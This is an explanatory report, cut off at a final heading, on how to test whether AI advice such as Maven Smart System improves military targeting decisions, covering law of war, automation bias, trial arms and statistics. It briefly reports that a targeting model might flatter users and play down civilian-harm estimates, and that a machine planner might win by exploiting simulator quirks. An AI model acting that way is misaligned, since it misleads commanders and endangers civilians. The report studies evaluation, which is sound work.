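# Evaluating AI advice for military decisions made under time pressure

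## What AI advice to commanders is, and what is claimed for it

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to inform or recommend a decision that a person formally makes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support software to the 1970s, when it used decision trees and hand-written rules; developers now train it on large datasets. In a military headquarters, such software labels objects in camera images, proposes targets, drafts and ranks plans, and answers questions about law or ethics. Evaluating it means finding out whether people decide better with its advice than without it, in the time they actually have.

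### One decision, step by step

In an invented case, a surveillance drone films a truck on a rural road. Something long, possibly a rocket launcher, lies under a tarpaulin on its bed. The truck stops beside a farmhouse, and the targeting cell (the small staff that handles such cases) estimates it has ten minutes before the truck leaves. Armed forces call this dynamic targeting, which means choosing and striking targets that appear during an operation, with minutes rather than days to decide. In the US manual on joint targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

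In the first two steps the cell has to notice the truck, locate it and identify it. A vision model can draw a box round the truck on the screen and label it a launcher. Even this box is advice, because without it the analyst might never have looked at that truck. While the cell tracks the truck, software can keep the sensor on it and update the estimate of the time left.

The cell makes most of its decisions in the "target" step, where it works out its options, checks them against restrictions and picks one. Here the system might combine the image with an intercepted radio call and propose the truck as a target, ranked above two others. It might then rank several courses of action, or possible plans for achieving the commander's aim: strike now with a large bomb from a jet overhead, wait eight minutes for a drone with a smaller missile, or keep watching. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy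 memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways that criticizes current US practice, describes a similar case in which the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already on station. The new option has a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm, and the commander and a military lawyer must weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes.

A language model could generate comments on the same choice. A legal comment might be that nobody has confirmed whether the farmhouse is empty, or that a strike this close to a home needs a more senior commander's approval. An ethical comment might be that the strike looks lawful, but that waiting for the truck to return to the open road would have little downside and could spare a family. Once the commander has decided, software can send the order and later help assess the damage.

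Advice is right in a different sense at each of these steps. Whether the truck carries a launcher is a matter of fact that someone may be able to establish later. Whether a proposed target is right depends on both the label and the commander's priorities. A ranked plan can only be better or worse than other plans, and nobody sees how the rejected ones would have turned out. Lawyers will agree about many legal comments but disagree about the hard ones, and reasonable people may disagree about ethical comments even when they share all the facts. So how often the labels are correct is little guide to the quality of the rest of the advice. When a strike may kill civilians, the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow the decision to authorise it to rest solely on a mechanical process or a casualty estimate.

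### Advice is not an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision, while a decision-support system leaves that decision to a person. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one kind of military AI often fails to transfer to another. The complaint that no human chose the target applies to autonomous weapons, for example, but the complaint about a decision-support system has to be that a person chose badly because of how the software presented the choice.

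The advisory systems have drawn less scrutiny. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that generates target recommendations or ranks plans. They attribute this to a presumption, which they reject, that such software preserves human judgment because it only shapes the use of force and does not carry it out.

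In practice the two can be close. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that favours wider use of these systems, describes how the US Army's system automatically passes target information and fire orders to artillery units once a human has approved them. Much then depends on how much thought that person gives to the approval.

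### Two current systems

The system is Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon began that project in 2017 because analysts could not keep up with the video from its drones. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls sixteen-hour days spent watching those feeds. The strongest official claims for the system also come from this statement. The technology company Palantir supplies the software, and users work from a shared map that draws on many sources of intelligence.

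The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank that had access to unpublished Palantir documents. Vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box. The user selects one, and an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same screen, and watches the result. Language models let users question the data in plain English, search for patterns across thousands of detections and develop courses of action. CSIS asserts that Maven speeds up targeting without loss of rigour, but its evidence is about speed and staffing, and it gives no error rates.

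In May 2026, Stanley put the number of users above 50,000. Two months earlier, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, had ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it its own budget line, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes plans for an eight-hour course for operators.

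NATO bought its own version in March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that this version reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. The announcement mentions extensive testing over the previous year, but in the only test it describes, the software scripted an exercise and generated the simulated enemy's responses, which is quite different from advising a commander.

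The language model inside these systems can change while the system's name stays the same, so test results apply only to the version the testers used. NATO's version accepts any model. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude supplied the language functions in the US version until the Pentagon moved in 2026 to make its suppliers remove it. Anthropic challenged that move in court.

The second system, Agent Network, is newer, and much less about it is public. MeriTalk dates its launch to 25 June 2026. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials at the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for itself) describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". They say the network does not select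 or strike targets autonomously. They promise rigorous testing and operational evaluation but publish no results, and Defense One (2026) reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. There is also a greater risk than with a search tool that a commander who gets used to the software raising every alarm may stop looking for what it has missed.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

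The shortest decisions are about whether to shoot or hold fire. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* has a separate term, combat engagement, for action so immediate that even dynamic targeting is not feasible. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators switched that function on. A person with seconds to decide can check almost nothing, so the advice amounts to an alarm. Testers can evaluate it as an alarm by showing crews a realistic mix of threats and harmless objects, with and without the system, and counting missed threats and false alarms and measuring reaction times.

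The decision about the truck by the farmhouse is made in minutes. There is time for a second look from another sensor or a call to a lawyer, but perhaps not both. A test at this pace needs a working cell with its usual roles, a running clock, and a record of which checks people make and which they skip. Showing a single operator a series of still images would miss most of how the cell works under time pressure.

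Planning takes hours or longer. In the US joint air tasking cycle, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, 72 hours pass between the commander's guidance and the start of the flying day it governs. Target development takes about 24 hours, matching targets with weapons and aircraft takes about 30, and writing the orders takes six, with some overlap. So staff have time to read a machine's draft plan, argue about it and amend it. It therefore makes sense to compare finished plans, either by playing them out against an opponent or by having judges score them without knowing who or what produced each one. US Air Force trials have begun to compare machine-made plans with human ones.

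A system can also move a decision from one timescale to another. Stanley claims that Maven and a related data platform cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but elsewhere in the same statement he says the time to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours. He does not define the start or end point for either measurement. If even the slower figure is right, staff no longer have days to question a recommendation, and a test that gave them days would make the system look better than it would in use.

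### The legal terms

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war. NATO stresses that a legal assessment must come before any engagement, because calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack. The assessment covers military necessity and three other principles.

- Distinction: attackers must distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
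- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and to reduce civilian harm, and must call the attack off if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful.

Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when its members may use force. They can be stricter than the law, so a strike on the truck might satisfy all three principles and still be forbidden without a general's approval. A system that gives legal guidance has to distinguish what the law forbids from what the rules of engagement forbid.

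In its guidance on sites with both military and civilian uses, NATO asks commanders to decide in good faith on the information available to them at the time. A strike that kills civilians may have been lawful if nobody could have known about them, and a reckless strike may happen to harm no one, so the outcome of a strike is the wrong basis for grading legal advice about it.

### Four outcomes of advice

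Advice can be right or wrong, and the person can follow it or reject it.

| | Person follows it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | The decision benefits, or the person would have got there anyway | A good recommendation goes to waste; a tendency to do this is algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | The error passes into the decision; a tendency to do this is automation bias | The person catches the error |

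A second form of automation bias, which the table leaves out, is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. If the vision model draws no box round the truck and the analyst therefore ignores it, the software has caused the cell's mistake even though nobody followed any advice. A force wants calibrated reliance, where people follow advice more when it is more likely to be right.

The rate at which people accept advice does not measure how well they tell good advice from bad. In an invented example, a system makes 100 recommendations to strike or to hold, of which 90 are right, and rejecting one means doing the opposite. The first cell follows 80 of them, chosen without regard to quality. It will typically follow 72 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones, and reject 18 right ones and 2 wrong ones, for 74 correct decisions. The second cell also follows 80, but its 20 rejections include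 all 10 errors, so it makes 90 correct decisions. A third cell that follows every recommendation also makes 90 correct decisions. The second and third cells are equally accurate but make different mistakes, which matters because a wrongful strike and a missed launcher have different consequences.

### The two claims, and the case on each side

Officials make two claims that need testing. The first is that the advice gives tactical advantage, meaning a better result against an opponent than the same force would get without the system. Feinberg promises in a memo obtained by DefenseScoop that Maven "reliably delivers decision advantage across all domains". Stanley goes further and tells Congress that the question is "not whether it works" but how to scale it. He cites the number of targets struck in Iran and the time saved, which measure activity and speed. He does not compare the results with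 what the same force would have achieved without the system.

The other claim is that AI gives useful legal or ethical guidance. According to Stanley, users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, can use more than 60,000 agents, some of which offer "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict" in place of static manuals. He does not say what share of their answers military lawyers would accept. The public claims about ethics are weaker. Officials at the Department of War say that testing and oversight will ensure Agent Network upholds US legal and ethical obligations, which is a promise about the system's effects, not a claim that it can advise a commander on a moral question.

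The advocates' best argument is that the unaided process can go badly wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, both despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. Planners still keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides that fall out of sync, which can get civilians or friendly troops killed. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer whom CSIS quotes that staffs once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Software that gathers the data, and does not tire, should leave more time for judgment. Advocates' favourite figure comes from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), which reports that with Maven, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had drawn on more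 than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The saving is striking even if the figure is only roughly right. But Probasco relied on interviews and on watching an exercise, and she compared peacetime exercises with a wartime cell. Equal performance with fewer people is also a gain in efficiency, and has not yet been shown to bring better results against an enemy.

Critics reply that the time saved will not necessarily go into judgment. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that language models raised the system's capacity from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up. Five thousand a day is one every 17 seconds, although many people would share the reviewing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in their memo that the software structures the choice before the human sees it,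 and that its recommendation is hard to verify independently under time pressure. They also raise technical concerns, including that a model may give users the answers they want and play down an estimate of civilian harm that would complicate the mission. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments with leading AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways infer, plausibly, that the failures would also occur in a fielded targeting system.

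## Stating the claim and designing the comparison

In 2023 the US Department of Defense declared that advances in data, analytics and AI enable "leaders to make better decisions faster, from the boardroom to the battlefield". *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) quotes this statement alongside similar hopes from Russia, China, Japan, Australia and NATO. Nobody could prove the US statement wrong, because it doesn't specify which leaders, which decisions, or what those decisions would be better than. An evaluator first has to replace it with a claim that a trial could refute.

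### The assurance case

An assurance case, also called a safety case, consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that links the two. *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence research laboratory Dstl, describes it as a logical structure for organising evidence about a large, complex system. That evidence covers both how developers built the system and the finished product.

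In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues explain why a case needs all its parts. A claim without evidence gives people unfounded confidence, while evidence collected without a claim meets the process requirements but doesn't help anyone reach a judgment. They worry most about cases that have both, but where nobody has examined whether the evidence supports the claim.

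Suppose a vendor reports that its vision model finds 95% of the rocket launchers in a set of test images, and claims that targeting cells will therefore make better decisions about trucks like the one by the farmhouse. Someone has to argue that the test images resemble what this drone sees on this road, including tarpaulins, that analysts will trust the model's correct boxes and question its wrong ones, and that the cell will learn about the launcher early enough to act. Any of these steps can fail even if the 95% figure is accurate. Writing out the argument shows what kind of test each step needs. Testers can check the images at a desk, but they need a trial with people to see what a cell does with the boxes.

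The person who writes an assurance case usually wants the system to pass and can choose evidence that supports that result. A second person, with nothing to gain from approval, should therefore be assigned to look for steps in the argument that fail. Even a sound case does not settle whether to field the system. Richard and colleagues treat that as a separate decision, normally made by an authority outside the test organisation who also weighs operational need, cost and schedule.

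### From a slogan to a testable claim

A testable claim names the users, the task, the conditions, the measure, the comparison and the margin that would count. For the truck, it might read as follows (all the figures are invented):

> Targeting cells of five trained operators must decide whether to strike, wait or hold fire against a vehicle near homes. They have ten minutes to decide, and one sensor is jammed. Cells using the system will choose the right option at least ten percentage points more often than equally trained cells using today's tools.

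The people who use the system in the trial should be those who will use it in war, with the same training they will get in practice. If the vendor's engineers operate it instead, the trial doesn't show how well a military headquarters would perform with it.

Each task needs its own claim. Probasco and colleagues criticise early demonstrations of language-model products that acted as an all-purpose "battle buddy", identifying enemy units, searching literature, generating courses of action and sending commands to drones. Success at one of those tasks is little evidence of success at the others, and users who cannot see which tasks have been tested will use the system for untested tasks too.

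Conditions matter because AI models often fail in settings that differ from their training data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that recognises flooded buildings from above. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The British rules on military AI, in the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* (2024), call the conditions a system is meant to handle its operational design domain. Developers must define that domain and demonstrate performance across it, including at its boundaries and in realistic edge cases. The system must also be shown to behave safely on inputs from outside the domain.

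A claim that AI advice makes decisions faster needs a start and an end point, for example from the moment the truck first appears on the feed to the commander's decision. The test must also account for accuracy, since a cell could get the best time by approving everything immediately. Testers can give every cell the same ten minutes and compare how often each is right, or let cells finish when they like and report both time and accuracy.

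People most often leave out the margin, the smallest gain that would justify fielding the software. A large enough trial can detect a gain of half a percentage point, which may not be worth the software's cost or the new ways it can fail. The authority deciding on fielding should set the margin before anyone sees a result, because afterwards whatever gain the trial found will start to look like enough.

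Sometimes the claim is only that the system does no harm. The Ministry of Defence suggests that where AI replaces or complements an existing method, an appropriate target may be "Globally At Least Equivalent" performance. It also accepts that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable. That is reasonable for route planning, but a targeting system could meet an overall target by improving on easy cases in open country while doing worse near homes. A claim about better decisions therefore needs a second claim about the worst errors, such as "and cells will choose no more unlawful strikes than before", with its own measure and margin.

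### Five comparison arms

A comparison arm is one of the conditions compared in a trial. Testers should assign people to arms at random and run the arms over the same period, with the same time limit and scenarios from the same pool. Otherwise, one arm may do better only because its staff were more capable.

The arm in which staff work without the AI shows what they would have achieved anyway. They should keep their current tools and colleagues, since a cell stripped of its usual map and chat channels would be too easy to beat. Evaluators who skip this arm tend to compare the system with the past, as Maven's advocates do with the targeting cell of 2003, although sensors, communications and procedures have also changed since then.

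The arm in which people work with the system tests what a force would field. It is easy to leave out because a vendor can test software on stored images much more cheaply, but testing the software alone cannot show which advice people will follow.

In the system-alone arm, testers record the system's top recommendation in each scenario and score it as if someone had carried it out. Even if nobody proposes using the system this way, the arm shows whether human review improves its choices or makes them worse. Without it, officials can call the human reviewer a safeguard when nobody knows whether that person catches errors.

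A fourth group of cells gets a simpler tool that shows the same data on the same shared map, with a plain sort by distance and time to strike but no AI model. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give a good reason to include this group, although they favour AI decision support. From two case studies, on ammunition supply and air tasking, they concluded that the main obstacle was getting access to data held by individual units, rather than writing the software. If that is right, much of the benefit may come from putting the data in one place, and a trial without this group would attribute all of it to the AI.

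Finally, an experienced human analyst can advise the cell, with the same information and time limit as the software. Any second opinion may help, even if only by making people stop and give reasons. Testers can have the analyst type into the same window the software uses, so that participants do not know who is advising them. This separates the quality of the advice from participants' feelings about machines. If the software answers in two seconds, however, participants will know it is not a person. Testers can delay its answers, but that removes one of its advantages, so they would need a second run at full speed.

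These invented results show how the arms work together.

| Arm | Right decisions | What the arm helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, current tools | 80% | How well the staff would have done anyway |
| People with a human analyst | 85% | Whether any second opinion helps as much |
| People with a simpler tool | 86% | How much comes from having the data in one place |
| People with the system | 90% | What the force would get if it fielded the system |
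| System alone | 93% | Whether human review adds anything |

A trial with only the first and fourth rows would show a gain of ten points. The simpler tool achieves six of those, so the AI model itself adds about four. The system alone is right 93% of the time and the cells using it 90%, but this difference is not enough reason to remove the people, because some errors are worse than others. If the system's seven errors in a hundred included five wrongful strikes and the cells' ten included only one, most commanders would want to keep the people. Testers should therefore report errors by type as well as in total.

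### Scoring decisions that have no agreed answer

Testers who write their own scenarios can decide the facts, such as whether a tarpaulin covers a launcher or a family is inside a farmhouse, and score the AI's judgments about them as right or wrong. They have no such answer key for whether to strike now or wait eight minutes for a smaller missile.

One solution is to have a panel of experts judge the decisions without knowing which arm produced each one. The testers put every decision into the same format, remove any phrasing that sounds machine-written, and give the panel only the information the cell had at the time. They leave out the outcome, because an expert who has heard that a strike killed a family will find it hard to call the decision reasonable. The experts can still misjudge a plan. Officers who learned the same doctrine may mark down a sound but unfamiliar plan, and a fluent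 written justification can make a poor plan look better.

Testers can check a panel by measuring how far its members agree, but raw agreement is misleading when most cases are easy. In an invented example, two lawyers each review the same 100 decisions and each accepts 90. They agree on 88 of them, which sounds excellent. But two people who accepted 90% at random would agree on 82% of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually achieve:

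kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

On this scale, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Each lawyer rejected ten decisions, but only four were the same. The cases on which they disagree matter most.

Low agreement among raters may mean that the instructions were vague, which testers can fix with clearer criteria and practice cases. It may also mean that the question has no settled answer. A single score would hide that, so testers can instead report the split and count how often each arm chose an option that no panel member would accept. High agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right, since raters with the same training can make the same mistake.

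Testers can also score the cell's decision by feeding it into a model of the battle and seeing how it turns out. This works best where physics governs the result, as with blast radius or a drone's arrival time, and much less well for predicting what the truck driver will do on hearing an aircraft. Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever been adequately validated. A machine planner may also win by exploiting a quirk of the simulator, especially if its developer trained it on the same one. Because a good decision sometimes ends badly, testers need to run each decision many times and compare the spread of results.

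Using a language model to do the scoring saves money, but the evidence on such judges, reviewed by Richard and colleagues, isn't encouraging. In the first benchmark that compared them with expert annotations of what AI agents did, no judge performed well across all types of task. Verdicts changed when someone reworded the scoring instructions without changing their meaning. In another experiment, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and this raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues conclude that model judges suit exploration and triage better than certification. A test team could use one to pick out cases for the human panel, provided the panel also sees a random sample of the rest.

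### How many decisions are enough

Suppose cells make the right decision 80% of the time now, and the claim is that the system will raise this to 90%. Two conventions fix the size of the trial. A two-sided 5% test accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. A power of 80% means that if the improvement is real, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. The standard formula for comparing two proportions then gives the number of independent decisions in each arm:

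n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1)]² / 0.10² ≈ 199

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power. The 0.85 is the average of the two success rates, and the 0.10 in the denominator is the difference between them.

Decisions by the same person are not independent, though. A cautious officer is cautious all day, so her tenth decision tells the testers less than a first decision from somebody new. The intra-person correlation measures this likeness, from 0 (her decisions resemble each other no more than they resemble anyone else's) to 1 (if one is right, they all are). With ten decisions each and a correlation of 0.2, the testers have to multiply the sample by

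1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

and 199 × 2.8 is about 557 decisions, or 56 people per arm. Asking each person for more decisions helps less than one might hope. At 40 decisions each the trial still needs 44 people per arm, and however many each person makes, it never needs fewer than 40.

The same problem affects the scenarios. If all 56 people face the same ten trucks, one odd truck can swing the result, and the testers learn about only ten situations, no matter how many decisions they record. They need to give each person a different selection from a large pool of scenarios.

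If a cell makes the decision rather than one person, each arm needs 56 cells instead of 56 people. With five members each, that is 280 people per arm, which few armed forces would release for a software trial. Having every cell work in both arms, on different scenarios, can reduce the numbers considerably because each cell is compared with itself. But cells may carry over what they learned with the system into the session without it, so a randomly chosen half should start with the system and the other half without it.

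Smaller differences require much larger samples to detect. Detecting the four-point gap between the simpler tool (86%) and the AI system (90%) in the invented table would take about 1,035 independent decisions per arm, or 290 people per arm with the same correlation. This comparison is the most informative about what the AI model contributes, but it is also the one a small trial is least able to make.

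Showing that a system does no harm also takes a large trial. A small trial that finds no significant difference might have missed a large one, so it doesn't show that the two arms are equal. The testers have to rule out a drop in accuracy bigger than an agreed margin. If the true accuracy is 90% in both arms, ruling out a drop of five percentage points takes about 566 independent decisions in each arm, with the same 80% power and a 95% confidence interval.

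### Rare failures

Some failures are so serious that an evaluation needs to test whether they happen at all. Suppose a system goes through n independent trials without recommending a strike on a protected site such as a hospital. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 300 clean trials still allow a failure rate of 1%, at 95% confidence. At the capacity of 5,000 targets a day that Katrina Manson reported for Maven, that rate would mean 50 such failures a day. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, while lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials.

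The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so running one scenario 300 times does not count as 300 trials. Richard and colleagues add that each step an AI agent takes shapes the next, and some agents keep memories between sessions, so repeated runs may not be independent. Correlated errors make the results look more certain than they are. Testers are more likely to find a failure if they search for it deliberately, for example by including hospitals that look like warehouses and misleading radio calls. Such a search is good at showing that a failure exists, but it cannot be used to estimate how often the failure will happen in service.

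### Fixing the plan in advance

A trial of a decision-support system can measure dozens of things, including accuracy, time, workload, confidence and the number of options considered. If a team tests 20 independent measures at the 5% level on a system that does nothing, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Registering the trial in advance keeps the team from picking that measure as its main result afterward. Before the first session, the team deposits a dated document with someone outside the program, specifying the main measure, the margin, the number of participants, the analysis and how it will count a cell that runs out of time. Dropping those cells would be a serious mistake, since running out of time is one of the failures the system is supposed to prevent.

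Suppose a registered trial finds no gain in correct decisions, but the cells with the system finish in six minutes while the others take nine. The team should report the time saved as a finding to test again, not as the result the trial was designed to test for.

The official requirement closest to registration is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests (tests under realistic conditions of use) of AI-enabled systems. Test organisations must define in advance what would make a test adequate, then carry out an approved plan. That plan can serve as registration if it specifies the main measure and the margin. Secrecy does not justify omitting them, because a sealed record on a classified network binds the team just as effectively as a public one.

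### Independent testers and unseen scenarios

The decisive trial should be run by testers who answer to someone who gains nothing from a sale, and they should freeze the software version before they start. A vendor that runs this trial can choose the scenarios, keep an engineer beside the operators, and stop when the results look good. Vendors still have good reason to test their own systems, and they find many faults that way.

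Testers also need data the developer has never seen. The Department of Defense manual separates four sets of data. Developers use training data to build the model and validation data to tune it. They share a third set, the test data, with the testers so that both can check the finished model in the same way. Only the testers have the fourth set. It must share no items with the other three, represent real operations, include conditions that are new to the model, and allow for erroneous inputs.

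The British Ministry of Defence has similar rules. It requires developers to keep training, test and verification data apart, and gives the verification data to a separate team. It recommends collecting this data separately where possible, because splitting one collection means testing the model on data that closely resembles its training data.

For advice on plans, law or ethics, the equivalent of an unseen image is an unseen scenario. The US manual bases its independent data on pre-existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, but a contractor who has spent years with the same headquarters may know those scenarios well, even if no file from them ever entered the training data. A scenario also becomes less useful once testers have told the vendor how its system failed on it. The vendor will fix the farmhouse case, for example, so a second pass on it proves little. According to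 the manual, the independent set should grow over time, and testers should keep the new scenarios to themselves until they have used them.

### What official guidance requires for human-machine teams

In 2021, test specialists met at a University of Maryland laboratory to discuss the operational testing of AI. According to ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024), they thought the greatest challenge was that developers paid too little attention to the human element. Official guidance has since covered that element at length, but its lists of what to examine are better than its instructions for measuring it.

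The US Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) calls for actual operators to work through whole scenarios in a controlled environment before operational testing begins. The department's guidebook for tests during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), added calibrated trust and human-machine teaming to the areas where testing is critical.

The 2024 manual is the most specific. It requires every test strategy to include a plan for evaluating the human-machine team. Among other things, testers must examine how often the system does its tasks correctly, how often it does things nobody intended, and how fast it responds. They must also examine whether users can predict and interpret what it does, including when it leaves the range in which it performs as expected, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. These measures are sensible, and the one about unexpected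 behaviour directly concerns automation bias. But the list does not include a comparison with the same staff working unaided. A program could satisfy every item by testing only staff who use the system, which would not show whether the system had improved anyone's decisions.

The manual contains the Pentagon's most detailed rules for testing human-machine teams, but it also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It therefore does not cover the kind of advice that is hardest to score, such as the courses of action that language models draft and their answers to questions about the law of armed conflict. The Department of Defense promises to update the manual when test procedures for generative AI and reinforcement learning mature.

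Developers of British systems must involve users in testing and analyse how the work divides between people and machine. The Ministry of Defence also wants training to include edge cases that put the team under stress, so that users learn when to trust the system. Where AI advises an operator, the ministry requires its teams to consider the performance targets of the process the AI joins or replaces. It also asks them to identify the operator's other sources of information, to understand how much influence the AI may have. This guidance comes closer than the American list to requiring a comparison with what people would have done without the system, but it does not require anyone to test that condition.

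NATO's work is at an earlier stage. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence described NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board as still developing a certification standard for responsible AI. In January 2026, NATO's research organisation released a report on meaningful human control. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026) summarises it as a study of how to balance human decision-making with increasing autonomy.

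Measurement is still the weak point of these evaluations. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the department's models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems as "not yet comprehensive or mature". Richard and colleagues left human supervision out of their assessment of test methods for AI agents, partly because studying it requires experiments with people, which the practices they reviewed did not include. An evaluator testing whether a targeting cell decides better with the system will have to design much of the trial without an official template.

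## Testing for tactical advantage

Most of the public evidence on tactical advantage comes from tests of software that writes courses of action, because these plans are easy to time, count and score. But a plan that scores well can still fail against a real enemy, partly because of how the software produced it.

### How software produces a course of action

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides military planning into analysing the mission, developing courses of action, analysing them and choosing one. Planning software works in much the same order. Staff enter the situation (their own units, the enemy's known or suspected positions, terrain and weather) and the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation should achieve. The software generates candidate plans, simulates each one, scores the results and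 shows the staff a ranked list.

A Swedish system illustrates these steps. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to position a defending battalion's platoons against an attack across Rådmansö, near the town of Norrtälje. The attacker has 13 armoured infantry platoons and three tank platoons. The defender has between one and 16 platoons and can send each to any of 14 "boxes", the places where fighting might occur.

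The first possible failure is in the input. The researchers took the attacker's routes and timings from a recorded simulation, but a real staff has to predict them. Park and colleagues warn that plans built on a poor forecast of the enemy may miss their objectives and put troops at greater risk. Even excellent software can't correct for a poor forecast, because it will be solving the wrong problem. The commander's intent can also lose some of its meaning when it is turned into computer input. An order such as "Delay them until dark, but keep the bridge usable" is clear to an officer but hard to express as a number.

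Next, the software generates plans. Sixteen platoons and 14 boxes allow 14¹⁶ arrangements, about two billion billion, which is too many to try. The software starts with 256 arrangements spread evenly across the possibilities and looks for improvements. Sometimes it moves one platoon to another box, usually a nearby one. More often it uses a genetic algorithm, which mixes two good plans or occasionally makes a random change. Each time it adds a plan, it discards the worst one. With ten platoons it tests about 4,500 arrangements, so it may miss the best one. A plan specifies only where platoons go, so the software also can't suggest other actions, such as mining a road.

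The simulation moves the defenders at 30 km/h and works out each fight from US Army tables of expected losses. It ignores terrain and weather. The attacking platoons keep to their routes however the battle goes, while the defenders can move after each victory. The software tries up to 40 new arrangements for every surviving platoon and continues with the best. The defenders therefore replan against an enemy whose future movements are fixed. Under these rules, seven defending platoons are enough to stop all sixteen attackers. In the best plan, one infantry platoon delays the attack at a forward box and five more wait for the main battle further back. A real attacker who met those five platoons might well change route.

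The software then scores each result. Leaving out terms that are the same for every plan, the formula is:

score = 1.1 × attacker's remaining strength − 0.2 × defender's remaining strength

Schubert and colleagues want to stop breakthroughs first, preserve their own force second and destroy the enemy third, but the weights in their score do not guarantee that order. In an invented example, plan A stops every attacker and leaves the defender with a strength of 0.10, for a score of −0.020. Plan B lets attackers with a strength of 0.02 through but leaves the defender with 0.30, for a score of −0.038. Lower scores are better, so the software would rank plan B higher. A commander might agree with that ranking, but someone needs to check this with them before the battle.

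When plans are ranked, the best ones tend to be near copies of each other. The Swedish system therefore groups similar plans and shows the best of each group, so that the commander has a real choice. With seven platoons, it found 51 groups, only two of which contained a winning plan. From this, the commander can see how little room there is for error.

With ten platoons, the whole process took 456 seconds on average. That would suit a staff with an hour to plan, but not a targeting cell with ten minutes. Schubert and colleagues conclude that such support is feasible. They did not have officers plan the same battle, so their results don't show whether it outperforms a human staff.

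### A high score without a victory

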